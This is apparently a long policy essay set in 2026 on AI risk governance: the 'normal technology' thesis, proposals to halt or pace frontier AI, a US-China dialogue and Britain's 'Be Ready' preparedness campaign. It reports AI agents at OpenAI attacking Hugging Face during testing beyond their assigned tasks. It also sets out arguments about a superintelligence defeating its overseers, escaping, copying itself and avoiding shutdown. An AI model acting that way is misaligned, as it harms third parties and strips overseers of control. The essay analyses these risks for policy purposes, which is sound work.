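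The 2026 essay offers three signs that an intervention is extraordinary and so needs a stronger justification. Such an intervention acts before anyone has demonstrated the harm, burdens people who did not cause it, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. SB 1047 would have shown the first two signs but not the third, because a legislature had passed it. The June order that suspended access to Anthropic's models seems to show all three.

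Two events of 2026 support the case made in "AI as Normal Technology". According to LSU's *Shaking Pandora's Box*, critics of Project Glasswing complained that giving Mythos Preview only to vetted organisations would widen a gap among defenders. The host of Tech Policy Press' *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI* observed that the open model Hugging Face used to analyse the July attack was Chinese. A ban on such models would have deprived Hugging Face of the tool that worked.

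But a few months can be valuable, as Mozilla's repairs to Firefox showed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and say that testing before release could give defenders time if governments did it well. They are less convincing on biology. Their 2025 essay treats bioterrorism as no more a risk of AI than of the internet, because information about weapons is already online. Researchers have since tried to measure whether AI provides more help than the internet alone, and the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models did not rule out a modest effect.

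### If AI turns out not to be normal

Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, and within a few years somebody builds a system that can defeat the people and programs watching it. A government that had followed their advice would have safer hospitals, more expert officials and better warning. It would also have encouraged companies to publish powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to be ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

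Restrictions are easier to reverse than the release of an open model, at least in principle. The American government once treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes and investigated a programmer for releasing some, but courts and later administrations undid most of those controls. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments rarely give up powers willingly, and that each new technology would bring demands for more. They are right to worry about that, but a bad law can still be repealed after years of argument. Because a published model can't be withdrawn, there is more reason to be careful about releasing the most capable open models than about the rest of their programme.

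Some harms might also be too sudden to recover from. A hospital can restore its files, but nobody can recover from extinction, and resilience would do little against a pathogen that spreads faster than anyone can respond. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that resilience includes defences that act beforehand, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. But these defences would have to work the first time, and nobody knows how much of the risk they would remove.

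Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, argues that AI is abnormal because its developers cannot foresee what new models will be able to do. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, he shares their view of the economy but thinks the danger justifies extraordinary restrictions. They object that he never specifies which ones. This objection is fair, but it does not answer his point about unforeseen capabilities, which are a difficulty for any defence that takes years to put in place.

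LawAI, a legal research group, is similarly uncertain but reaches the more modest conclusion that governments should preserve their options. It considers a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution a real possibility within ten years. Most of the measures in the first three rows of the table would help governments keep their options open. The two camps could therefore start on most of the programme together and disagree only about licences and open models.

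### Their predictions and the events of 2026

In their September 2025 guide, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable, and that "AI as Technology" might have been a more accurate title. They also separated their economic argument from their safety argument, so that a reader could accept one without the other. They admitted that if they were wrong, they would probably be entirely wrong.

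The most common objection is that people are adopting AI far faster than they adopted electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. The guide argues that trying a product is different from reorganising work around it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day. In surveys, the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 per cent between 2023 and 2024.

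Those figures are now old. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan acknowledged that programmers had adopted AI agents very quickly, but said that even in programming, the industry had barely begun the final stage, reorganising itself. His team had also found that across about two years of new models, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time may succeed every time at 70 per cent of its tasks, or fail unpredictably at any of them, and a business can safely automate work only in the first case.

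Thompson agrees that economic growth and unemployment have so far looked ordinary. That is consistent with "AI as Normal Technology", but the essay allows decades for the last stage, so it could also be consistent with very fast progress in the earlier ones. Poor reliability is also less reassuring about attackers, because they can try again. Mythos Preview failed in most of its early runs against AISI's simulated network, but a single successful attack could still harm a company.

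A second objection is that AI might soon do AI research, with each system building a better successor. Narayanan and Kapoor were sceptical in 2025, though they conceded in a footnote that success would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. By July 2026 Narayanan was telling researchers to take the possibility seriously. He still doubted that it would lead automatically to superintelligence, because the slowest steps often happen outside the laboratory. A new drug, for example, may need clinical trials that last 10 to 15 years.

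*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all of the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and human researchers might still advance much faster with agents doing their engineering.

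Narayanan expects AI systems to improve themselves first at tasks where a computer can check the answer. That is only partly reassuring, because breaking into a computer is one of those tasks. A program can check immediately whether an attack has worked, without slow real-world testing such as a clinical trial.

The 2025 essay also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is narrower than it looks, because Narayanan and Kapoor discount a test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate voluntarily. An AI system could therefore win debates and raise more money than professional fundraisers without refuting the prediction. An experiment that could refute it would involve persuading people to harm themselves, which few researchers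 could do ethically.

At first sight, Narayanan and Kapoor had a stronger case for claiming that tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders. Schneier, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, counts Mozilla's repairs as a gain for defenders but expects a more dangerous and volatile world, since attackers will have the same tools. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, think there may be a few years of constant hacks before software makers learn to patch continuously. Narayanan and Kapoor now warn that the transition will not be smooth by default. Defenders may eventually gain the advantage, but attacks could do serious harm before then, for example to a hospital.

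The July break-in is the hardest test of their argument. *At a glance*, which lists their most important essays up to August 2026, includes none devoted to it. They had written in the guide that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard", and that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. OpenAI's agents did their damage during development, before the company had trusted them with real work, so the gradual testing that would have stopped the paperclip robot gave no protection. OpenAI itself said the agents' actions were misaligned with the tasks it had given them.

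The remedies still look much like the ones Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Better isolation, or the monitoring that OpenAI had not switched on, might have prevented the break-in, and they may be right that such controls are not especially hard to build. But much of the damage was to Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. By their own account of mines and steamboats, companies that can let others bear the harm from poor safety tend to do so until regulators stop them.

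## Proposals to halt or slow the development of superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor would let AI keep improving while society strengthens its defences. Some people think that no defence would hold against a superintelligence and that governments should therefore stop anyone from building one. The heads of several AI companies want to keep building, but more slowly.

### The open letters

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangerous technologies, published its pause letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend the time writing shared safety rules, which outside experts would check. If the laboratories did not pause quickly, it asked governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Stuart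 Russell, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a six-month pause "made little sense" at the time because nobody would have known what to do with it. He says models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way, and compares studying their faults to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair criticism of the pause but a less fair one of the safety rules, since Amodei now wants outsiders to check his own company's work.

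In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The statement proposed no measures, which is presumably why the heads of competing companies could all support it. That November, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries including the United States and China acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but none of them agreed to limit it.

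In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories to the call.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The best-known case for a halt is a book published in September 2025 by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, and Soares is its president. Their claim, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, take as their starting point, is that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. The argument has four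 premises:

1. Developers grow AI systems without understanding them.
2. The goals such a system ends up with will differ from the ones its developers intended.
3. If a superintelligence came into conflict with humanity, it would win.
4. Humanity would not get a second attempt.

The first premise is the least controversial, and Amodei and Clark accept most of it. Training automatically adjusts as many as trillions of parameters, and nobody can edit them by hand to give a model a particular goal. Researchers can sometimes find the parts of a model that correspond to a particular idea, but Scher and colleagues point out that most of the model's workings are still not understood.

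Yudkowsky and Soares support the second premise by comparing training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it gave them a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy. People then invented contraception and sweeteners that provide no energy. A trained AI might similarly come to pursue things that happened to go along with success in training, and do so in ways nobody foresaw once it was powerful enough.

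Critics reply that evolution had no foresight, whereas developers can examine a model's behaviour and retrain it. Amodei's point about models' jumble of humanlike motives also counts against this premise. A commenter in a discussion of his essay, *On the Adolescence of Technology*, answers that a system could have many complicated goals and still pursue them ruthlessly. The commenter also considers single-mindedness a carefully argued conclusion rather than a hidden assumption, as Amodei calls it.

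The July break-in offers some support to both sides. Nobody had wanted OpenAI's agents to attack another company, but some of the agents refused to take part. The attack is good evidence that a model's goals can differ from its developer's. It is much weaker evidence for the claim the argument depends on, that the goals will differ so much that the model doesn't care whether people survive.

Sharp disputes the third premise, arguing that people who fear AI assume humans will be powerless to intervene. Launching nuclear weapons requires several people, most large companies keep offline backups, and making a biological weapon that could kill billions would be very hard. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that this list covers only the attacks we have thought of, and that someone playing chess against the best computer program can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

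The comparison to chess favors the AI, because both players start with the same pieces and can see the whole board. An AI would start without factories or soldiers, and a good chess player can beat a much better one who starts with too few pieces. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the AI could earn or steal money and pay people who didn't know they were working for it. That is plausible, but it would take time, and somebody might notice.

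The fourth premise is the reason Yudkowsky and Soares don't trust ordinary engineering. Early rockets exploded, and engineers studied the wreckage and built better ones. If a superintelligence escaped and killed everyone, nobody would be left to study the failure. Critics reply that developers are already learning from weaker systems, and Amodei calls current models a "gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that those lessons will carry over. A method that works on a system too weak to escape might fail on one strong enough to do so, and nobody can safely test it there.

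The disagreement depends partly on how much more capable each new model is than the last. If progress comes in small steps, people can find most problems while they are still survivable. If AI systems take over AI research, the steps might become much larger.

Someone who doubts several of the premises can still end up worried. If they thought each one 90 per cent likely, assuming that the earlier ones were true, they would give all four together a 66 per cent chance. At 70 per cent each, the chance would be 24 per cent. Yudkowsky has long warned that people who multiply probabilities like this tend to get a number that is too low, because they forget how much more likely the later steps become once the earlier ones have happened. But even 24 per cent is above the 10 per cent chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues consider sufficient reason for a halt. They reason that governments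 already impose strict rules on the nuclear industry to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

### MIRI's treaty

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted a treaty to carry out such a halt. The United States and China would lead it and control its executive council, and other countries would join because of their influence, the benefits of membership or the threat of sanctions. The treaty would limit training by the number of calculations it takes:

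| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No permission needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

The proposed treaty would ban training above 10^24 operations, which would stop companies from training many ordinary models as well as the next frontier model. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open models from 2025, took roughly four and five times that amount. California's laws on frontier models start at 10^26 operations, a hundred times the treaty's limit. Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised AI for uses such as self-driving cars.

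Inspectors could enforce these limits because frontier training requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each did 500 trillion calculations a second, about half its rated maximum, they would take four years to reach 10^24 calculations but only about two weeks to reach 10^22. Someone hiding 16 chips could therefore train a model that should have been monitored, but could not easily train a banned one.

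| What inspectors would have to do | How they would do it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Find the chips already sold | Sales records, compulsory registration, electricity use, intelligence, surprise inspections | A government hides some before the inspectors arrive |
| Track new chips | Monitoring of the factories that make them | Smuggling, or a new factory in a country outside the treaty |
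| Check how owners use the chips | Inspectors in data centres, and later tamper-resistant devices on the chips | Operators disguise training as ordinary use |
| Stop banned research | Interviews, whistleblowers, and a list of approved training methods | Researchers work out new methods in secret |

Scher and colleagues seem more reluctant to propose the ban on research than any other part of their plan. They think it is needed because better methods cut the calculations required for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years developers could use 10^24 calculations to match a model that now requires 10^26, and the limit would have lost most of its purpose. A single invention can also speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues estimate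 that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, which would make monitoring it feasible but intrusive for them.

Inspections can reveal secret cheating, but they can't stop a country from openly leaving the treaty. Because the treaty would let countries keep their chips, a country that left could resume training quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the chip factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, which would give other countries longer to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose the weaker version so that people could keep using existing AI.

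They also warn that the treaty has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model. If an existing model could do much of AI research, governments would have to control how people used it as well as what they trained. In November 2025 they thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors had been driving much faster progress since the summer. The plan may therefore already need stricter controls.

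### The calls to slow down in 2026

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given place may build AI above a certain capability level. Supporters of pacing expect the next model to be built, but later than it otherwise would be. Under a halt, nobody builds it unless certain conditions are met first.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* later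 reported more than 1,290 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the employees turned to the government. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating. A company that slows down alone loses business to its rivals and may not make the world any safer.

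Amodei's essay of September 2026 asked for an actual slowdown. He gave two reasons, the July break-in and the growing use of AI to build better AI, known as recursive self-improvement. He thought that even an extra year or two, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether a company keeps its promises.
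2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis also expressed support. In these replies, none of the three men committed his company to delaying the training of its next model.

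*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objected that Amodei was the wrong person to set the pace, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown agreed among the leading companies could protect their lead. Amodei answered part of this objection on 30 November, when he conceded that self-regulation was not enough and proposed a law.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law he proposes would require risk assessments before training or internal use, compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and evaluators inside every frontier company. A company that built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop future frontier models, except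 for work on safety. Regulators could also block training or release above capability levels set by an expert agency, unless safety had improved to match. This last rule would amount to a halt if safety did not improve, although Amodei does not call it one.

Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that it also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and suspended general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI had already paused some of its own training after its agents escaped. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so the industry had not visibly slowed overall.

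People who want a halt think all this is too little. Representative Greg Casar calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence, which he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed in a bill (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI had criticised an earlier essay by Amodei for focusing on how companies release AI, arguing that governments needed to restrict development worldwide. Zvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. The complaint is reasonable, since a 90-day wait helps only if people can find what is wrong with a model in that time.

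### The dialogue between the United States and China

A treaty on MIRI's lines would need the United States and China, which have both shown little interest in one. Alberto reports that Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. In September 2026, however, the two countries agreed to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it would meet by November.

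On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

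Xi Jinping called on China and the United States to ensure that AI always remained under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The same day, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). His government tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips that week. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

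None of the reported agreements limits what either country may train. They are closer to the first stage that Scher and colleagues propose, in which countries build confidence and share information before they accept restrictions. Even people who reject a halt could find an incident channel useful, because a government attacked by runaway agents needs to know quickly that nobody ordered the attack.

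### A rival may gain

Amodei rejects a halt mainly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He thinks American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies had to wait 90 days after each model and Chinese companies did not, two waits could use up a six-month lead. The real loss would be smaller, because companies could continue other work while they waited.

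Supporters of a treaty agree that a country stopping alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so they want a halt that binds both countries. They also think that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else. If they are right about that danger, their argument is strong. But if developers can control superintelligence, being first could be an enormous advantage, and each country would have a much stronger reason to cheat.

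A halt would look more practical if American and Chinese officials could inspect some of each other's data centres and count the chips. If either side discovered a large secret data centre, agreeing to a halt would require a great deal of trust.

### Power may concentrate

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will control what people read and hear (TVW). Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a related objection to Amodei's law. He complains that Amodei has written at length about making AI trustworthy but nothing about the officials who could switch it off (Freedom Bunker).

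MIRI's treaty would need many such officials, and would also track researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, and propose to limit them with narrow legal authority, openness and control by several countries. But they think the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. Their comparison depends on superintelligence being near. If it is decades away, people would live under monitoring for a long time and get little protection from it. "AI as Normal Technology" similarly warns that drastic measures could backfire. The case for a halt would be stronger if one company pulled far ahead, and weaker if officials used chip inspections to favour certain companies or punish critics.

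### People would wait longer for the benefits

Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a long halt would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. Scher and colleagues reply that people would keep today's AI and specialised medical systems, but concede that the world would give up some benefits.

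How long a delay is justified depends heavily on the probability of disaster, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that more capable AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save an average of 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive, which would justify about 13 years of delay. The median sceptic in the forecasting collaboration put the risk at 0.12 per cent, so even a halt that removed all of it would justify less than two years of delay. At the median concerned participant's estimate of 20 per cent, a halt that removed half the risk would justify more than a century. Counting future generations would favour a longer halt, while a halt that did not reduce the risk would not justify any delay.

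People can check the assumption about medicine by seeing which AI systems produce new treatments. A halt would set medicine back less than Amodei fears if specialised systems keep producing them, and more if the important discoveries come only from the most capable general models.

### Enforcement may cause a war

The treaty's members would first use diplomacy and sanctions against a country that tried to build superintelligence, but could escalate to other ways of disrupting it. Yudkowsky was more explicit in Time magazine in 2023, writing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. Such a strike could start a war between nuclear powers. It might also rest on a mistake, as the invasion of Iraq did, because a data centre that trains a banned model can look much like one that runs an online shop.

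Supporters answer that the danger of war already exists. Scher and colleagues point out that a country may be tempted to strike first if it thinks a rival's AI is about to make its nuclear deterrent useless. Inspectors could show that a suspicious building was harmless before anyone attacked it. This is a good argument for inspection, but inspection doesn't require a commitment to use force. Governments would make a halt safer if they agreed beforehand what proof they would need before using force and who would judge it. If they couldn't agree on that, a treaty with military enforcement could be more dangerous than no treaty.

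### Evidence that would change the case

The most important evidence would be about whether people can control more capable models. The case for a halt would be much stronger if testers found a model that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, as in the forecasters' crux, especially if its developer had believed it was safe. The case would also be stronger if AI systems began to design their successors with little human help, because the people checking them would have less time to find mistakes.

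The case for a halt would be weaker if researchers could examine the inside of a model and correctly predict how it would behave in unfamiliar situations, and could do so for several generations of increasingly capable models. Scher and colleagues would lift the ban after years of success on such problems, provided that governments also had strong controls on misuse. A halt would also be much less useful if somebody trained a dangerous model on a few ordinary computers, because inspectors could no longer find such projects by looking for chips, and the ban would mostly restrain people willing to obey it.

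## Britain's "Be Ready" campaign and what fear does to people

On 22 October 2026 the British government launched "Be Ready", a campaign that asks households to keep enough supplies to manage for three days if services such as power and water fail. The government was trying to get people to prepare without frightening them, but some took the campaign as a warning about AI.

### What the campaign asks for

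The Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026) announced the first stage of a three-year campaign. Officials want people to look after themselves for a few days if they can, so that the emergency services are free to help those who can't. More than 500 charities, businesses and other organisations have agreed to pass on the advice. France, Ireland and the Netherlands also tell people to prepare for three days.

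The checklist starts with three litres of drinking water per person per day and food that needs no cooking or refrigeration (IBTimes UK, *UK Government Emergency Preparedness Guidance Urges Supplies for Disruptions Including Cyberattacks*, 2026). Cooking and washing take more water. Official advice in 2024 suggested ten litres a day for comfort, according to a report on the news-sharing site Nordot. The table gives the amounts for a household of four eating three meals a day, with a week's supplies for comparison.

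| For four people | Three days | Seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking water, at 3 litres each per day | 36 litres (18 two-litre bottles) | 84 litres (42 bottles) |
| Water for all uses, at 10 litres each per day | 120 litres | 280 litres |
| Meals that need no cooking | 36 | 84 |

The household also needs a torch with spare batteries, a battery-powered or wind-up radio, a charged power bank, first aid supplies, any essential medicines, and a paper list of important telephone numbers. The checklist includes notes and coins because card payments may fail. It recommends ready-to-feed formula for babies because parents may not be able to boil water safely.

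None of this has to be expensive. Suppose a two-litre bottle of water costs 50p, a tinned meal £2, and the torch, radio and power bank £45 together. The water would then cost £9 and the food £72. The family will eventually eat the food, so the lasting expense is £54, or about £11 a year if everything else lasts five years. A family that would pay £1,000 to avoid three days without supplies should buy them if the chance of needing them in any year is above about 1 per cent, whatever it thinks about AI.

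### Whether the campaign is about AI

The Cabinet Office's announcement uses last winter's storms and the summer's wildfires as its examples, and mentions neither AI nor cyber attacks. The campaign's website lists cyber attacks alongside severe weather, but the passage IBTimes UK quotes from it does not mention AI.

Wes Streeting, the defence secretary, linked the campaign to AI. The day before the launch, developers had disclosed two critical flaws, found by AI agents, in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. Criminals were soon trying to exploit the flaws. Clarke and Paul report in *Streeting urges households to stockpile for crisis as UK under threat* that the government took 32 of its own services offline. In Reuters' *UK tells public to keep three days' emergency supplies at home* (2026), Streeting predicted that such incidents would become more common as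 AI made it easier to get around traditional defences. He also blamed hostile states, organised crime and climate change for the growing danger.

The government said the PHP outage showed why the campaign mattered, but people don't run short of water when a government website goes offline. A cyber attack on French supermarket chains that month was a better example. Gulf Times' *Don't panic* (2026) reports that refrigerators warmed up in hundreds of stores, which had to throw food away.

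The official record gives little support to the idea that the British authorities had been talking about AI all along. A columnist for TechCentral.ie came to that conclusion in December, after a series of warnings that AI might break encryption. The government has published advice for households since May 2024, and the Cabinet Office says much of it has not changed. According to LBC's *Oliver Dowden to tell Brits to stockpile*, the deputy prime minister at that time was already planning to mention cyber attacks and war. The government also announced its measures against AI risks separately, ten days before "Be Ready", in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

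By December ministers were speaking about AI more directly. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told MPs that criminals had probably used AI tools in an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He also warned that AI was reaching a "tipping point" at which it could cause significant harm, according to Global News' *Open 2 bank accounts in case of cyberattack and AI disruptions*. This is a fear of people misusing AI for a kind of attack they were already carrying out without it. Tinned food is a sensible precaution against such attacks, but it would do little against the loss of control that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

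### How people reacted

Streeting wanted people to be "alert but not alarmed". On the BBC's Question Time, an audience member accused him of scaremongering and predicted panic buying. He replied that the campaign was about everyday threats such as wildfires, flooding and frozen pipes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Britain Tells Households to Stockpile Three Days of Supplies*. His reply describes the Cabinet Office's announcement well, but it fits less well with his speech earlier that day, in which he asked whether people were ready for hostile states or terrorists to disrupt essential supplies. Other critics thought the government had publicised the campaign too little, and PoliticsHome's *Government Criticised Over 'Lacklustre' National Resilience Campaign Launch* (2026) reported their complaint the next day.

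In a 2024 poll reported by LBC, more than 40 per cent of people lacked three days' food and water, and only 15 per cent had an emergency kit. In the ten days after the campaign's launch, sales of bottled water rose by 67 per cent, tinned and jarred food by 37 per cent and hand sanitiser by 83 per cent, according to figures from the research firm Worldpanel by Numerator, reported by IBTimes Australia. The electronics retailer Maplin reported a 284 per cent rise in torch sales.

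Those percentages make the buying sound more panicked than it was. If people in Britain normally buy about 40 litres of bottled water each per year, they buy just over a litre in ten days, and a 67 per cent rise adds about 0.7 litres per person. The checklist amount is nine litres each, so the extra water would have fully supplied only about one person in twelve. Total food shop sales rose by just 0.8 per cent in October. Some shoppers may have been reacting to the news about PHP.

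Small purchases can still empty shelves if everyone makes them at once. When British shops ran short in March 2020, the research firm Kantar found that few people had bought unusually large amounts. Most of the shortage came from people adding a few extra items and shopping more often. The "Be Ready" advice to check the cupboards first and buy missing items gradually is therefore sensible, because it reduces the risk of shortages if many people follow the campaign.

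A later report raised doubts about whether three days was enough. London Loves Business, relaying Politico, reported that officials in the housing ministry's resilience team had informally advised civil servants at a meeting to store a week's food and water. The account comes from one unnamed attendee, who recalled hearing that a power failure would also stop the water supply, which might take seven days to restore. The government declined to change its public guidance when asked about the advice.

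Officials may have a good reason to ask for only three days, since more people will comply with an easier request. But if they think a week without water is possible, they should explain why they chose the smaller figure. People who discover the difference for themselves may be slower to trust the next campaign.

The advice about bank accounts became firmer as people repeated it. ITPro's *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says* quotes Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, suggesting to The Times that people think about whether they had more than one account and could manage if their only provider went down. Cavaglieri's *5 reasons you need a backup bank account*, written for the consumer group Which?, reported that he had "urged households" to protect their money.

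On 2 December Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the BBC that he had two bank accounts and that others might consider doing the same. IBTimes UK's *UK AI Minister Says Britons Should Have Second Bank Account* (2026) reports that Downing Street called this his personal view. Narayan also said that British banks were among the best protected in the world. Anyone who read only the headlines could easily have thought the government expected the banks to fail.

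### What frightening messages do

In psychology, a "fear appeal" is a message that warns of a threat in order to change behaviour. Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) gave students at Yale University booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The frightening version made students more likely to say they would get vaccinated, but no more likely to do it. Some students were also given a map showing the campus clinic and asked to work out when they could go. About 28 per cent of them got the vaccine, compared with 3 per cent of those who had only read a booklet, though only about 60 students took part in this comparison. Students who received the practical instructions without a booklet about the danger did not go, so a little fear seems to have helped.

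In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a model that would explain such results. People first judge how bad a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they ask whether the recommended action would work and whether they could do it. People who answer yes to both tend to act. People who feel threatened but helpless try to get rid of the fear instead, by denying the danger, avoiding the subject, resenting the person who warned them or, in some cases, panicking.

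"Be Ready" describes a moderate threat and gives people easy things to do, while Coxon's message that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade gives most readers nothing to do. If Witte is right, many people will dismiss that message however good the evidence for it is, so their dismissal is not a good reason to think the evidence is weak.

Fear can also wear off before people have finished preparing. In *Action stations*, Driscoll (2026) recalls hearing in 2022 that Russia had put its nuclear forces on alert. He bought batteries, candles, a camping light and a power pack, then lost interest before he got to the food and water. Most of the friends he asked also doubted they could manage for several days.

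*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest test of fear appeals, combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. It compared people who had received a fear appeal with people who had received a less frightening message or none. On average, the fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. If scores are normally distributed, the average person who received the fear appeal would score higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

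Fear appeals worked better when they told people what to do, stressed that the danger was severe and likely to affect them, and asked for a single action instead of a repeated one. Buying a torch fits these conditions better than worrying about AI every day. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, which counts against the part of Witte's model that predicts denial.

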